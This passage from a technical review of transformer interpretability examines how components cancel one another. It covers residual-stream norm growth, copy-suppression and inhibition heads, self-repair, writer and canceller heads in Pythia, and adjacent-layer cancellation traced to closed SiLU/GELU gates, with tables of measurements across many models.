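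Layer normalisation is the proposed reason why overshadowing old content with a larger write is easier than cancelling it. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) on one text and (6, 8) on another. Normalisation turns both into (0.6, 0.8), up to a fixed factor. To cancel the first number, a layer would have to write −3 on the first text and −6 on the second, but it receives the same input both times. A write that overshadows the old content doesn't have to match its exact size.

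The weights offer some support for this. The matrices through which GPT2-XL's attention heads copy information grow with depth at about the same rate as the heads' outputs, so training built at least some of the growth into the weights. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* acknowledges that the explanation for why this happened is only a guess. In some other models, the stream's norm shrinks across some layers, which requires cancellation. A model could do this if it can predict what the norm will be.

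The residual stream would grow to some extent even if the growth had no purpose. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that the sum of $L$ unrelated writes of length one has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. After 36 such writes, the stream has a length of about 6, and a later layer needs a write of about that size to overwrite it.

Later layers don't always write enough to overshadow what came before. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), weight decay discourages the large writes this would take, so later layers tend to have little influence on the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of the writes relative to the stream drops sharply near the middle of the model and stays low until the last few layers.

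Exact erasure is also possible in theory. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a feedforward layer can remove a stored vector of length one if it can separately normalise the part of the stream that holds the vector. The vector then reaches the layer at a known size. Standard language models normalise the whole stream at once, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly.

The projection ratio can tell the two processes apart. If a head writes (1, 0) and a later layer adds (0, 5), the first vector makes up much less of the normalised stream, but its projection ratio is still 1. The fall to 0.12 in GELU-4L is therefore real cancellation, although it was imprecise. The six heads removed less than 70% of L0H2's write on a quarter of the samples, and overshot on another quarter, removing more than 113%. We would expect this imprecision if normalisation makes a vector's size hard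 to recover.

### Copy suppression

Researchers first found suppression in GPT-2 Small, and it puzzled them. In a sentence such as "After John and Mary sat down, Mary passed the salt to", the model should predict "John". Several attention heads, known as name movers, copy "John" to the output, but a few later heads, known as negative heads, lower its score even though it is the right answer.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained what one of these heads, L10H7, does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", because words that have appeared in a text often appear again. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

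The head's weights fit this description. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. When the stream points along a token's unembedding row, as it does when the model predicts that token, the head attends more to that token than to any other for 96% of the vocabulary.

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only when it attended to one of the tokens the model was already predicting most strongly, and then only the part that lowered that token's logit. This preserved 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions across a large collection of web text.

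This account does not fully explain what triggers the head. On the name task, L10H7's attention to "John" depended slightly more on the part of the name movers' output perpendicular to the unembedding row of "John" than on the part along that row. Under this account, the part along the row should determine the attention.

Even so, L10H7 is good evidence for useful cancellation in a language model. Its effect depends on the text and targets particular tokens, and removing it makes predictions worse on average. The cancellation is mostly in the logits. If an earlier head raised the logit for "love" by writing along that token's unembedding row, L10H7 also cancels part of the vector that head wrote, but it leaves the part perpendicular to the row in the stream.

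### Suppression that depends on the prompt

Other heads in GPT-2 Small, called inhibition heads, keep a name mover head from copying the wrong name by making it attend less to the name that appears twice. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studies four of these inhibition heads.

The matrix through which each inhibition head copies information can be split into 64 parts, each of which can only write along a single direction. In each head, one or two parts overlapped far more than the rest with what the name mover head reads. Removing the most important part from a single inhibition head usually reduced the name mover's attention bias toward the correct name by 7–14%.

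The signal in this channel is a single number. Its sign determines which of the two name positions the name mover's attention is steered away from, whatever the names are. The cancellation therefore happens in the attention score, where the inhibition head's contribution offsets the other contributions that would draw attention to the repeated name.

Merullo and colleagues found that the model uses a similar three-dimensional space to track items in a list. With more items, the space gets crowded and the model makes more mistakes. So the same kind of channel can carry a useful inhibition signal and also be subject to harmful interference.

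Larger models suppress answers that a negation in the prompt rules out. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) studied how Gemma 3-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, changes its answer when a statement is negated. When the researchers restored what one attention head copies from the answer's tokens to what it was without the negation, the log-probability of the original answer rose by 0.129, while that of the new answer fell by only 0.028. In one example, the negation changed the answer from "Red" to "Blue", but the head lowered "Red" and raised words related to black, so other parts of the model must have produced "Blue".

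In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked Llama-2-7b-chat a factual question and told it not to use the right answer. They divided the model into 1,057 components and found that 35 of them, mostly attention heads, were enough to suppress the answer as strongly as the whole model did. But these components worked in different ways, and some were easily triggered by words that weren't forbidden. When the forbidden word was "floor", the model gave "California" as the location of the Golden Gate Bridge with a probability of 96.3%. Adding "from California" to the description of the assistant lowered this to 17.7%, because the suppressing heads attended to "California".

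### Self-repair

Later components often partly compensate for a removed one, which researchers call self-repair. Suppression is one cause of it. If a name mover no longer raises "John", a negative head has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues removed the three main name movers from GPT-2 Small and found that two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which started copying the name.

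Researchers had previously studied self-repair in narrow tasks or by removing whole layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked at individual heads across the full range of training text and concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Part of it comes from normalisation, because removing one write often shortens the residual stream vector, and normalisation then scales up everything that is left.

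Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that there is a common explanation after all, which is that the later components were already opposing the removed component before anyone removed it. They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict.

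The researchers varied the signal from these core neurons gradually instead of deleting it. They called the strength of the signal $\lambda$. It is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they have the values they would have for the opposite statement. A later neuron's contribution to the right verdict followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

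Suppose a neuron has an own value of 1 and a $\gamma$ of −3. It contributes −2 in the normal model and +1 when the core signal is gone. It follows the same rule throughout, but to someone who compares only these two points, it seems to switch from opposing the right answer to supporting it in order to repair the damage.

Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 neurons and other directions whose outputs were related to words for truth or falsehood. Of these, 68 responded reliably to the core signal, and 52 of the 68 opposed it. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect. A sample chosen another way might have a different share of opposing neurons.

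Neurons whose input weights were better aligned with the core neurons' writes tended to respond more strongly, so the opposition wasn't uniform shrinkage of everything in the stream.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar result in Pythia-410M. Researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from the text, one at a time. Copy suppression weakened as they did so and had almost disappeared by the tenth.

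When a later component responds to an earlier one by partly cancelling its output, removing the earlier one changes the answer by less than its direct contribution. For example, if a head adds 3 to an answer's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1, direct logit attribution gives the head a share of 3. Removing the head lowers the logit by only 2, because the neuron's −1 disappears as well. Both numbers are correct, but the 3 measures only the head's direct effect, while the 2 includes the neuron's response.

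### Writers and cancellers

Suppression doesn't always help with the task. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found groups of heads that consistently work against the right answer when a model has to learn a rule from examples.

Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers, labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, then a fifth pair for the model to label. In the "hierarchical" task, the label might depend on whether the two numbers added up to more than 7. In the "modular" task, it depended on whether their sum was divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Wang tested three Pythia models on both tasks, which gave six combinations.

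Wang chose the heads in two steps:

1. Direct logit attribution picked out 20 to 30 heads in each combination. Wang took the 20 to 27 heads with the largest contributions for or against the right label, along with any others whose contribution clearly depended on how the examples were labelled.
2. Wang then compared prompts that asked about the same pair of numbers but followed different rules. Changing the rule changed the model's preference between A and B, and Wang measured how much of that change each head produced through its direct effect on the output. Heads that produced at least 5% of it in the right direction were "writers", and those that produced at least 5% in the wrong direction were "cancellers".

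This gave 54 writers and 27 cancellers across the six combinations, with some heads counted in both tasks. Wang then removed each group on 500 new prompts by setting its outputs to zero. The table shows how much this changed the log of the odds in favour of the right label:

| Task and model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy without cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
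| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

In the 410M model on the hierarchical task, the effects of the writers and cancellers largely offset each other. Removing the writers multiplies the odds of the right label by 0.78, and removing the cancellers multiplies them by 1.34. If the effects add in log-odds, removing both groups should change the log-odds by −0.25 + 0.29 = +0.04, and the actual change was almost exactly zero. Someone who removed all 14 heads together and looked only at the average log-odds would conclude that the heads had nothing to do with the task.

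The balance is only approximate. On other sets of 500 prompts, removing both groups changed the log-odds by −0.05 to −0.07. When Wang replaced the heads' outputs with their averages instead of zero, the change was −0.17.

The writers and cancellers offset each other in the final scores, but there is no evidence that the cancellers read what the writers wrote. Most cancellers come after at least one writer, but some writers come after all the cancellers, so no canceller can be responding to those. The heads seem to contribute to the scores independently, with some pushing toward the wrong answer.

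The cancellers respond to the prompt. In each combination, Wang took the canceller with the most negative contribution and shuffled the information it read from different positions, without changing its attention. This removed 52–83% of its negative contribution.

The accuracy gains of 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points are harder to interpret because the models were not good at these tasks to begin with. If the numbers in the prompts are random, always choosing the more common label would be right about 61% of the time on the hierarchical task and 71% on the modular one. Some of the gains could therefore come from the models choosing that label more often. With averages instead of zeros, accuracy rose in five of the six combinations and fell by 0.2 points in the other.

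### Why would training keep heads that hurt?

One answer is calibration, meaning that a model's confidence should match how often it is right. Language models train on the negative log of the probability they give to the correct token, so they pay heavily for confident mistakes. Suppose "love" is the right next word 60% of the time and "war" the other 40%. A head that lowers the probability of "love" from 90% to 60% changes the loss like this:

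| Correct word | Loss with "love" at 90% | Loss with "love" at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| "love" (60% of cases) | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| "war" (40% of cases) | 2.30 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The head makes predictions worse in most cases but much better on average. If researchers test it only on sentences where "love" is right, it will look harmful. This could explain the negative heads in the name task, where the name that earlier heads copy is nearly always correct.

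McDougall and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small is slightly overconfident, and that removing the direct effect of attention head L10H7 makes it underconfident. Most other heads make the model more confident. L10H7 lowers the loss on average, but it raises the loss on almost as many tokens as it lowers it on. The researchers caution that better calibration could be a side effect and not the reason the head developed.

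They also suggest that negative heads may develop to correct other heads that copy too readily. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that copying came first in Pythia models learning the name task. Early in training, some heads copy the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. At its worst, the 160M model ranked the right name above the repeated one in only 32% of cases, even though its predictions on general text kept improving.

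The head that later suppresses the repeated name did almost nothing at that stage, giving less than 1% of its attention to the name's second mention. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the fully trained version of this head into the early model, it produced 35–68% of the eventual improvement in the preference for the right name, depending on the model. This is strong evidence that suppression can develop to correct earlier copying. However, this head lowers the wrong name's score, while the negative heads in GPT-2 Small lower the right name's score.

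Calibration doesn't fully explain Wang's cancellers, because removing them changed the model's answers. A head that only made the model less confident would bring the scores of A and B closer together without changing which was higher, so removing it would leave accuracy the same.

Wang offers evidence for a different explanation, that the same heads are useful in other tasks. The cancellers that the 410M model uses in the hierarchical task also help it produce antonyms, and removing them lowers the logit of the correct antonym by 1.56. Training lowers the average loss over all text, and presumably very little of that text involves labelling pairs of numbers by a hidden rule. Training could therefore keep a head that helps with more common tasks even if it makes the model worse at this one.

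The evidence for reuse is limited, however. The cancellers from the modular task had no clear effect on antonyms, and both groups still suppressed the right answer when the model had to name a country's capital. The strongest canceller in the 410M model also supports antonyms, but removing it alone lowers the right antonym's logit by only 0.07. A better test would be to remove the cancellers and measure the loss on ordinary text. If the loss rose, the heads would be helping with other predictions.

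## Adjacent layers that write against each other in language models

Cancellation also happens between whole layers, where it is much more common than suppression by a few heads. On almost every token in many language models, what one layer adds to the residual stream points partly against what the previous layer added. Some researchers think layers use this cancellation to remove unsuitable features, while others attribute it to a quirk of the MLPs' activation function.

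### How often adjacent layers cancel

Arjun Patrawala and colleagues presented *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* at NeurIPS 2025 and revised it in September 2026. For each token, they added each layer's attention and MLP writes, then calculated the cosine similarity between the totals for every pair of layers. They averaged the results over about 100,000 tokens from WikiText.

For adjacent layers, the cosine averaged about −0.2 and was typically between −0.3 and −0.15, with the lowest values around −0.4. Layers further apart wrote in mostly unrelated or similar directions. The Gemma, Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen2 families showed this pattern, but GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not. It was strongest in roughly the first two-thirds of each model's layers.

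If two writes have length 1 and a cosine of −0.2, the second removes a fifth of the first. Only 4% of the second write's squared length lies along the first write's direction, so the second layer mostly writes in other directions.

Still, −0.2 is far from chance. The cosine between two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.016. Real writes are much larger in some dimensions than in others, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared each layer's write at one token with the next layer's write at a different token. Those cosines averaged −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033.

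The comparison between different tokens also rules out a fixed offset, so adjacent-layer cancellation passes the input test. If one layer always added the same vector and the next always removed it, their writes would cancel no matter which tokens the researchers paired.

The amount of cancellation varies between tokens. The researchers counted how many of the 31 pairs of adjacent layers in Llama 3.1 8B had a cosine below −0.1 at each token of 100 generated texts. A newline averaged 12.4 such pairs, and "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation tended to have higher counts than ordinary English words. In long documents, the count rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of earlier text.

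Patrawala and colleagues suggest that cancellation is more common where a token's meaning depends on its context. They point out that the marker at the start of a text, which has no context, had no cancelling pairs. This is weak support, because the first token also carries the massive activations described earlier, which can dominate a cosine.

The average of −0.2 may also overstate the cancellation. For *Closed Gates Leak*, Harvey Dam and Ganesh Gopalakrishnan ran the released code on Llama 3.1 8B. For the pairs starting at layers 4 to 19, where the effect is strong, the average cosine was −0.13 in the base model and −0.12 in the instruction-tuned version. The strongest single pairs had cosines of −0.23 and −0.21. Over all adjacent pairs, the averages were only about −0.03.

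### Propose and reject

To test whether the next layer responds to the previous layer's write, Patrawala and colleagues scaled that write up and down in the next layer's input. As they scaled it up, the next layer wrote against it more strongly, and the relationship was almost linear. When they removed the write completely, the next layer wrote in the direction of the missing vector, which resembles self-repair.

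This shows that the next layer depends on what the previous layer wrote, but a layer that shrinks everything it reads would give the same result.

The researchers therefore asked whether the next layer opposes some directions more than others. They used the layer's Jacobian, a matrix $J$ that describes how its output changes when its input changes slightly. If someone adds a small vector $\Delta$ to the input, the layer's write changes by about $J\Delta$. The part of that change along $\Delta$ depends only on the symmetric matrix

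$$\bar{J} = \tfrac{1}{2}(J + J^\top)$$

The eigenvectors of $\bar{J}$ are perpendicular directions, each with a number called an eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is −1, adding one unit along that direction makes the layer write one unit less along it, which cancels the addition. If it is 0.5, the layer adds another half unit. If it is 0, the layer leaves the added unit unchanged.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. Patrawala and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues for the 50 directions that contained the most of the previous write. The eigenvalues clustered near −1 and +0.5 where the two layers cancelled, and formed a single cluster near 0 where the layers had a cosine near zero. They concluded that the next layer completely removes some parts of the previous write and reinforces others.

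They called their explanation the propose-and-reject hypothesis. A layer writes several candidate features, and the next layer uses attention to gather more context and removes the ones that don't fit. For example, at "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. If the hypothesis is right, a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer would mix lasting features with features that the next layer removes.

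The researchers write that they "do not explicitly test" the hypothesis. They never showed the next layer removing a candidate feature that they had confirmed was wrong. The 50 directions contained only a little over 15% of the previous write's variance.

Adjacent layers also cancel in OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, which normalise each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. This counts against a simpler explanation, in which layers write too much because their normalised input doesn't include the length of the stream, and the next layer removes the excess. Normalising each block's output should make that correction less necessary.

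The timing is also puzzling. If cancellation frees up space, a later layer could cancel the information after several layers had used it. Cancelling it immediately leaves only one layer to use it.

### What the next layer would have written anyway

Dam and Gopalakrishnan approached the question by removing the previous layer's write from the next MLP's input and measuring what changed. They divided the next layer's write along that direction into three parts, each measured as a fraction of the previous write's length:

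- Attention, $A$, is what the next layer's attention heads write along the direction.
- Co-writing, $C$, is what the next MLP writes along it when the previous write is absent from its input.
- Damping, $D$, is how much less the MLP writes along it because the previous write is present.

The next layer's total write along the direction is then

$$A + C - D$$

The two layers cancel if the damping is larger than attention and co-writing together. These are the averages for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, if the previous write has length 1:

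| Contribution | Amount along the previous write |
|---|---|
| Previous layer's write | 1 |
| Next layer's attention | −0.022 |
| Next MLP's co-writing | +0.275 |
| Next MLP's damping | −0.497 |
| Amount left | 0.756 |

The damping removes about half of the previous write, but co-writing restores more than half of what was removed. The cosine measures only the net result, so it misses most of the interaction.

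The result of the scaling experiment can therefore be explained without a repair mechanism, as with the self-repairing neurons described earlier. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention and co-writing together contribute about +0.14 and damping contributes about −0.28, so the next layer writes about −0.14 along the direction of the previous write. Removing the previous write removes the damping and leaves about +0.14.

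### Why a closed gate still passes a signal

If $z$ is the normalised stream, a neuron in a gated MLP writes

$$\phi(g \cdot z)\,(u \cdot z)\,d$$

Here $g$ is its gate weight, $u$ its input weight and $d$ its output weight. The gate is closed when $g \cdot z$ is zero or negative. With a ReLU as $\phi$, a closed gate would block the neuron completely. Most models instead use SiLU or GELU, two smooth functions that dip slightly below zero:

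| Gate reading $g \cdot z$ | ReLU | SiLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.76 | 1.95 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.16 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.004 |

Suppose a neuron's input and output weights are the same unit vector, and the stream contains 1 unit of that direction. With SiLU and a gate reading of 2, the neuron adds 1.76 units. With a gate reading of −1, it moves the amount closer to zero, subtracting 0.27 units if the stream contains 1 unit and adding 0.27 if it contains −1.

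Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, had already described this reversal in single neurons. They imagine a neuron that makes "review" a more likely output when the model predicts a verb. If the model weakly predicts something other than a verb, the gate reading is slightly negative, and the neuron makes "review" less likely instead.

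Dam and Gopalakrishnan call a neuron strengthening if its output weight points even slightly along its input weight, and weakening if it points the other way. These names describe what the neuron does when its gate is open. In the middle layers of ten gated models with SiLU or GELU, they found that 53–91% of neurons were strengthening and 62–83% of gates were closed at any one token. A closed SiLU or GELU gate outputs a small negative value, which reverses the neuron's effect, so most strengthening neurons were subtracting a little of the direction they would add to with an open gate.

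Gerstner and Schütze found a similar pattern in 12 gated models using a stricter definition. The typical neuron's input and output weights pointed in similar directions in the early and middle layers and in opposing directions near the end. This fits with the cancellation occurring in the first two-thirds of the layers, although it seems odd at first that neurons that strengthen directions are most common there.

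Each closed neuron contributes little, but a layer has thousands of them. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that a gated MLP writes against a random direction in its input by 15–46% of that direction's size on average, depending on the model. This average includes both the 62–78% of directions that the MLPs shrink and the rest, which they amplify.

The researchers also broke down the damping of the previous write by neuron group. In Llama-3.2-1B, closed strengthening neurons contributed 0.531, more than the total of 0.497, because open strengthening neurons offset part of that contribution. Across the ten models, closed strengthening neurons accounted for 71–140% of the damping.

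Models without gates have no closed gates to leak, so their damping needs a different mechanism. In Pythia-160M, active weakening neurons produce it. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) found similar neurons in models they trained. In their largest model, which had 405 million parameters and no gates, 83% of neurons wrote against the direction they read, up from half before training. In most layers, the neurons' combined output opposed their input along most directions.

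### Does the next layer single out the previous write?

A general tendency to shrink whatever is in the stream could produce cancellation without rejecting anything in particular. To check for selectivity, Dam and Gopalakrishnan made small changes to an MLP's input along different directions and measured how strongly the MLP damped each one. The directions included the token's own previous write, the same layer's write at other tokens, and random vectors. The table gives the damping per unit:

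| Model | Own previous write | Write at another token | Write in another document | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.474 | 0.506 | 0.513 | 0.456 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.329 | 0.352 | 0.357 | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.263 | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.255 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.178 | 0.180 | 0.185 | 0.148 |

In all ten gated models, the MLP damped the previous layer's write at the same token slightly less than that layer's write at another token. In nine of them, it damped the same-token write to within 9% of how much it damped a random direction. Most of the damping therefore doesn't depend on what the previous layer wrote, and adjacent-layer cancellation fails the content test for whole writes.

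The researchers then repeated the Jacobian analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, with the original text and method for choosing pairs. They found the same two clusters of eigenvalues for the previous write, but the write at another token had them too. The last column gives the layer's response to one unit along the whole direction, where a negative number means that it writes against it:

| Direction | Eigenvalues below −0.75 | Eigenvalues above +0.25 | Overall response |
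|---|---|---|---|
| Own previous write | 37% | 29% | −0.339 |
| Write at another token | 41% | 16% | −0.350 |
| Random direction | 18% | 8% | −0.306 |

The contrast between cancelling and non-cancelling pairs was also less informative than it looked. In the non-cancelling pairs, the layer's response was weaker for all three directions, at about −0.13 each. Selecting pairs that cancel selects tokens and layers where the general shrinking is strong.

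These results are partly consistent with propose-and-reject. A layer that removes unsuitable features might well damp another token's write more than the token's own, because features from another token are less likely to fit. The token's own write also had more eigenvalues above +0.25, as expected if the next layer keeps what suits the token. But rejecting unsuitable features wouldn't explain why the layer opposes a random direction almost as strongly. If the layer does reject features selectively, the effect is small in these averages.

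Comparing whole writes also can't rule out that a layer rejects a few individual features. Dam and Gopalakrishnan acknowledge that testing for this would require a feature dictionary.

General damping helps explain why cancellation is concentrated in adjacent layers, even though no layer responds specifically to the latest write. In the ten gated models, the MLP two layers after a write damps it 90–95% as strongly as the MLP in the next layer does. But by then, the layer in between has often removed some of the write, and attention writes more along its direction, which shifts the balance towards reinforcement.

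Closed gates also help explain which tokens have the most cancellation. Tokens at which closed strengthening neurons were more active tended to have more cancellation, even among tokens of the same type and similar frequency. The correlation ranged from a moderate −0.49 to a very weak −0.07 across models.

### How the damping develops

Adjacent-layer cancellation develops during training. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent cancellation after 5% of training. It began to appear in the middle layers by 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, then strengthened and spread. This happened before any instruction tuning.

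In OLMo-1B, a smaller model from the same family, Dam and Gopalakrishnan could track co-writing and damping separately. Between 2 billion and 3 trillion training tokens, co-writing stayed between 0.12 and 0.18, while damping rose from almost zero to 0.30. The average cosine turned negative between 33 and 64 billion tokens.

The neurons responsible for the damping changed during that time. At first, it came mostly from open weakening neurons, as in models without gates. Later, closed strengthening neurons produced most of it. Two arrangements of weights with opposite signs produced the same damping in one training run, which could mean that training favours the damping itself.

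Oh and colleagues have other evidence that this opposition between weights isn't simply an accident of how networks train. In their models without gates, output weights came to oppose input weights within the first few percent of training on ordinary text. This did not happen when they trained on the same tokens with their order removed, so the opposition depends on patterns in language. When they swapped output weights between neurons and continued training, the swapped weights grew to oppose the input weights of their new neurons. These results don't show that the purpose of opposing weights is to cancel earlier layers.

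### Training the negative signal away

If closed gates cause the cancellation, it should disappear without their negative signal. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 249 million tokens. They gradually reduced the negative part of SiLU to zero over the first 131 million tokens. For comparison, they gave an identical copy the same training without changing SiLU. They did this three times with different data orders and averaged the results:

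| | Cosine between adjacent layers | Damping of the previous write | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.184 | 0.336 | 2.685 |
| Continued training, SiLU unchanged | −0.170 | 0.320 | 2.723 |
| Continued training, negative part removed | +0.021 | −0.002 | 2.888 |

Removing the negative part eliminated the cancellation and nearly all of the damping. In the only run on Llama-3.2-1B, the same procedure changed the cosine from −0.222 to +0.148, compared with −0.181 in the unchanged copy. These results are strong evidence that closed gates cause the cancellation in these two models.

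Removing the cancellation also made both models worse. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the loss was 0.165 nats (natural-log units) higher than in the unchanged copy, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 15%. In Llama-3.2-1B, the loss was 0.341 nats higher, which lowers that probability by about 29%. Cancellation therefore appears to pass the removal test.

But the intervention removed everything that closed gates do, not just their effect on the previous write. Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in OLMo-7B in which the negative part of SiLU reinforces the prediction "again" after words such as "once". Removing such effects could raise the loss even if the cancellation were useless. Qwen2.5-0.5B was also still recovering when training ended.

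Training new models without the negative part avoids the need for a finished model to adapt to its removal. Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained small models with 51 million parameters on a billion tokens, using two random initializations. The models without the negative part had 32% of the usual damping. Their average loss was 3.439, compared with 3.441 for normal models, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

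So a network that has learned to rely on closed gates does worse without them, but one trained without their negative signal may do just as well. The result for massive activations was similar. The small models provide only limited evidence, because adjacent layers didn't come to cancel even in the normal ones, or in a pair of models with 125 million parameters trained on 12 billion tokens. The experiments also couldn't detect loss differences below about 0.01 nats, and a difference that small would matter in a large model.

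Training seems to use the negative signal when it is available. In the normal small models, 79% of neurons in the middle layers became strengthening, compared with only about 45% in those without the negative part. However, Qwen2.5-0.5B didn't rebuild its damping in 118 million tokens of training after the negative part was removed, although it could have used open weakening neurons, as OLMo-1B once did. If shrinking the stream were very valuable, we might expect some sign of rebuilding, but 118 million tokens is little training for a pretrained model.

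Dam and Gopalakrishnan also tried removing the negative part from finished models without retraining them. This broke all ten, so the results are weak evidence about normal behaviour. Zeroing the half of the gate outputs that were closest to zero was gentler, and the models kept working. It lowered the damping to 74–89% of its normal value and raised the cosine in every model. Most of the zeroed outputs came from closed gates. When they instead disabled enough open gates to cause the same rise in loss, the damping changed by no more than 2%, so damage to the model doesn't explain the effect.

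### Which models cancel

The table lists the models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured, from the most cancellation to the most reinforcement. It covers the layers from roughly one-eighth to five-eighths of the way through each model. The researchers left out the first token and the five dimensions with the largest values, and subtracted each layer's average write so that constants would not affect the cosine.

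| Model | Gate | Attention and co-writing | Damping | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | SiLU | 0.253 | 0.497 | −0.222 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | SiLU | 0.148 | 0.336 | −0.184 |
| OLMo-1B | SiLU | 0.143 | 0.318 | −0.170 |
| Pythia-160M | None | 0.196 | 0.361 | −0.155 |
| Gemma-2B | GELU | 0.128 | 0.273 | −0.145 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SiLU | 0.141 | 0.276 | −0.127 |
| Phi-3-mini | SiLU | 0.100 | 0.148 | −0.052 |
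| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | 0.108 | 0.151 | −0.041 |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU | 0.141 | 0.177 | −0.035 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | SiLU | 0.136 | 0.145 | −0.029 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | SiLU | 0.195 | 0.118 | +0.031 |
| ProSparse-7B | ReLU | 0.056 | −0.011 | +0.055 |
| ReluLLaMA-7B | ReLU | 0.082 | −0.006 | +0.073 |
| GPT-2 medium | None | 0.227 | 0.127 | +0.091 |
| GPT-2 | None | 0.319 | 0.141 | +0.148 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Similar to SiLU | 0.222 | −0.013 | +0.187 |
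| OPT-1.3B | None | 0.226 | −0.025 | +0.212 |

Six models have a cosine below −0.1. In four others, adjacent layers cancel only slightly. One of these four is Mistral-7B, which belongs to one of the five model families in which Patrawala and colleagues reported the effect.

A model can also damp the previous write without cancelling it. GPT-2 has about as much damping as Llama-2-7B, but its next layer writes three times as much along the previous write. Patrawala and colleagues had suggested that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, might explain why GPT-2 and Phi were exceptions. Phi-3-mini does cancel, but this was hidden by a constant component that its adjacent layers share. The component points the same way in both layers, which raises the cosine from −0.052 to +0.083 unless it is subtracted.

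A constant can also mislead in the other direction, as it does in ProSparse-7B. Without the subtraction, the model's cosine is −0.218, one of the lowest, but this cancellation is mostly between constants, so it fails the input test. ProSparse-7B and ReluLLaMA-7B are versions of Llama-2-7B that other developers retrained with ReLU gates, which block the negative signal. Their average damping across random directions is only 11% of the original model's.

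OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small MLPs and uses only a few of them for each token. OLMoE uses eight of 64 per layer, and gpt-oss-20b uses four of 32. Adjacent layers do not cancel on average in either model. OLMoE's cosine fell from +0.193 to +0.031 during training on 5.1 trillion tokens, moving in the same direction as OLMo-1B's, but it did not get as far. In gpt-oss-20b, all 23 pairs of adjacent layers reinforced each other.

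Two models aren't enough to show that mixtures of experts behave differently in general. Closed gates don't predict which models have adjacent layers that cancel. Among the ten gated SiLU or GELU models other than gpt-oss-20b, those with more damping also tended to have more co-writing, and the cosine depends on the difference between the two. Dam and Gopalakrishnan explain where the damping comes from but not why co-writing varies with it.

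### Larger models

Apart from gpt-oss-20b, the models in the table have at most 8 billion parameters. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* examined Llama 3.1 70B, but compared each layer's write with the whole residual stream instead of the previous layer's write. On ten maths problems, the first layer's write was nearly unrelated to the stream, and the next few layers mostly reinforced it. Most of the remaining layers in the first half wrote against it. Around the middle of the model, the cosine between each layer's write and the stream abruptly became positive.

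*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) uses the same measure to compare models. It averages the cosines over attention blocks, MLPs and whole layers, and defines a model's effective depth as the point where the average changes from negative to positive. Both papers interpret negative values as a sign that features are being erased, and positive values as a sign that they are being strengthened.

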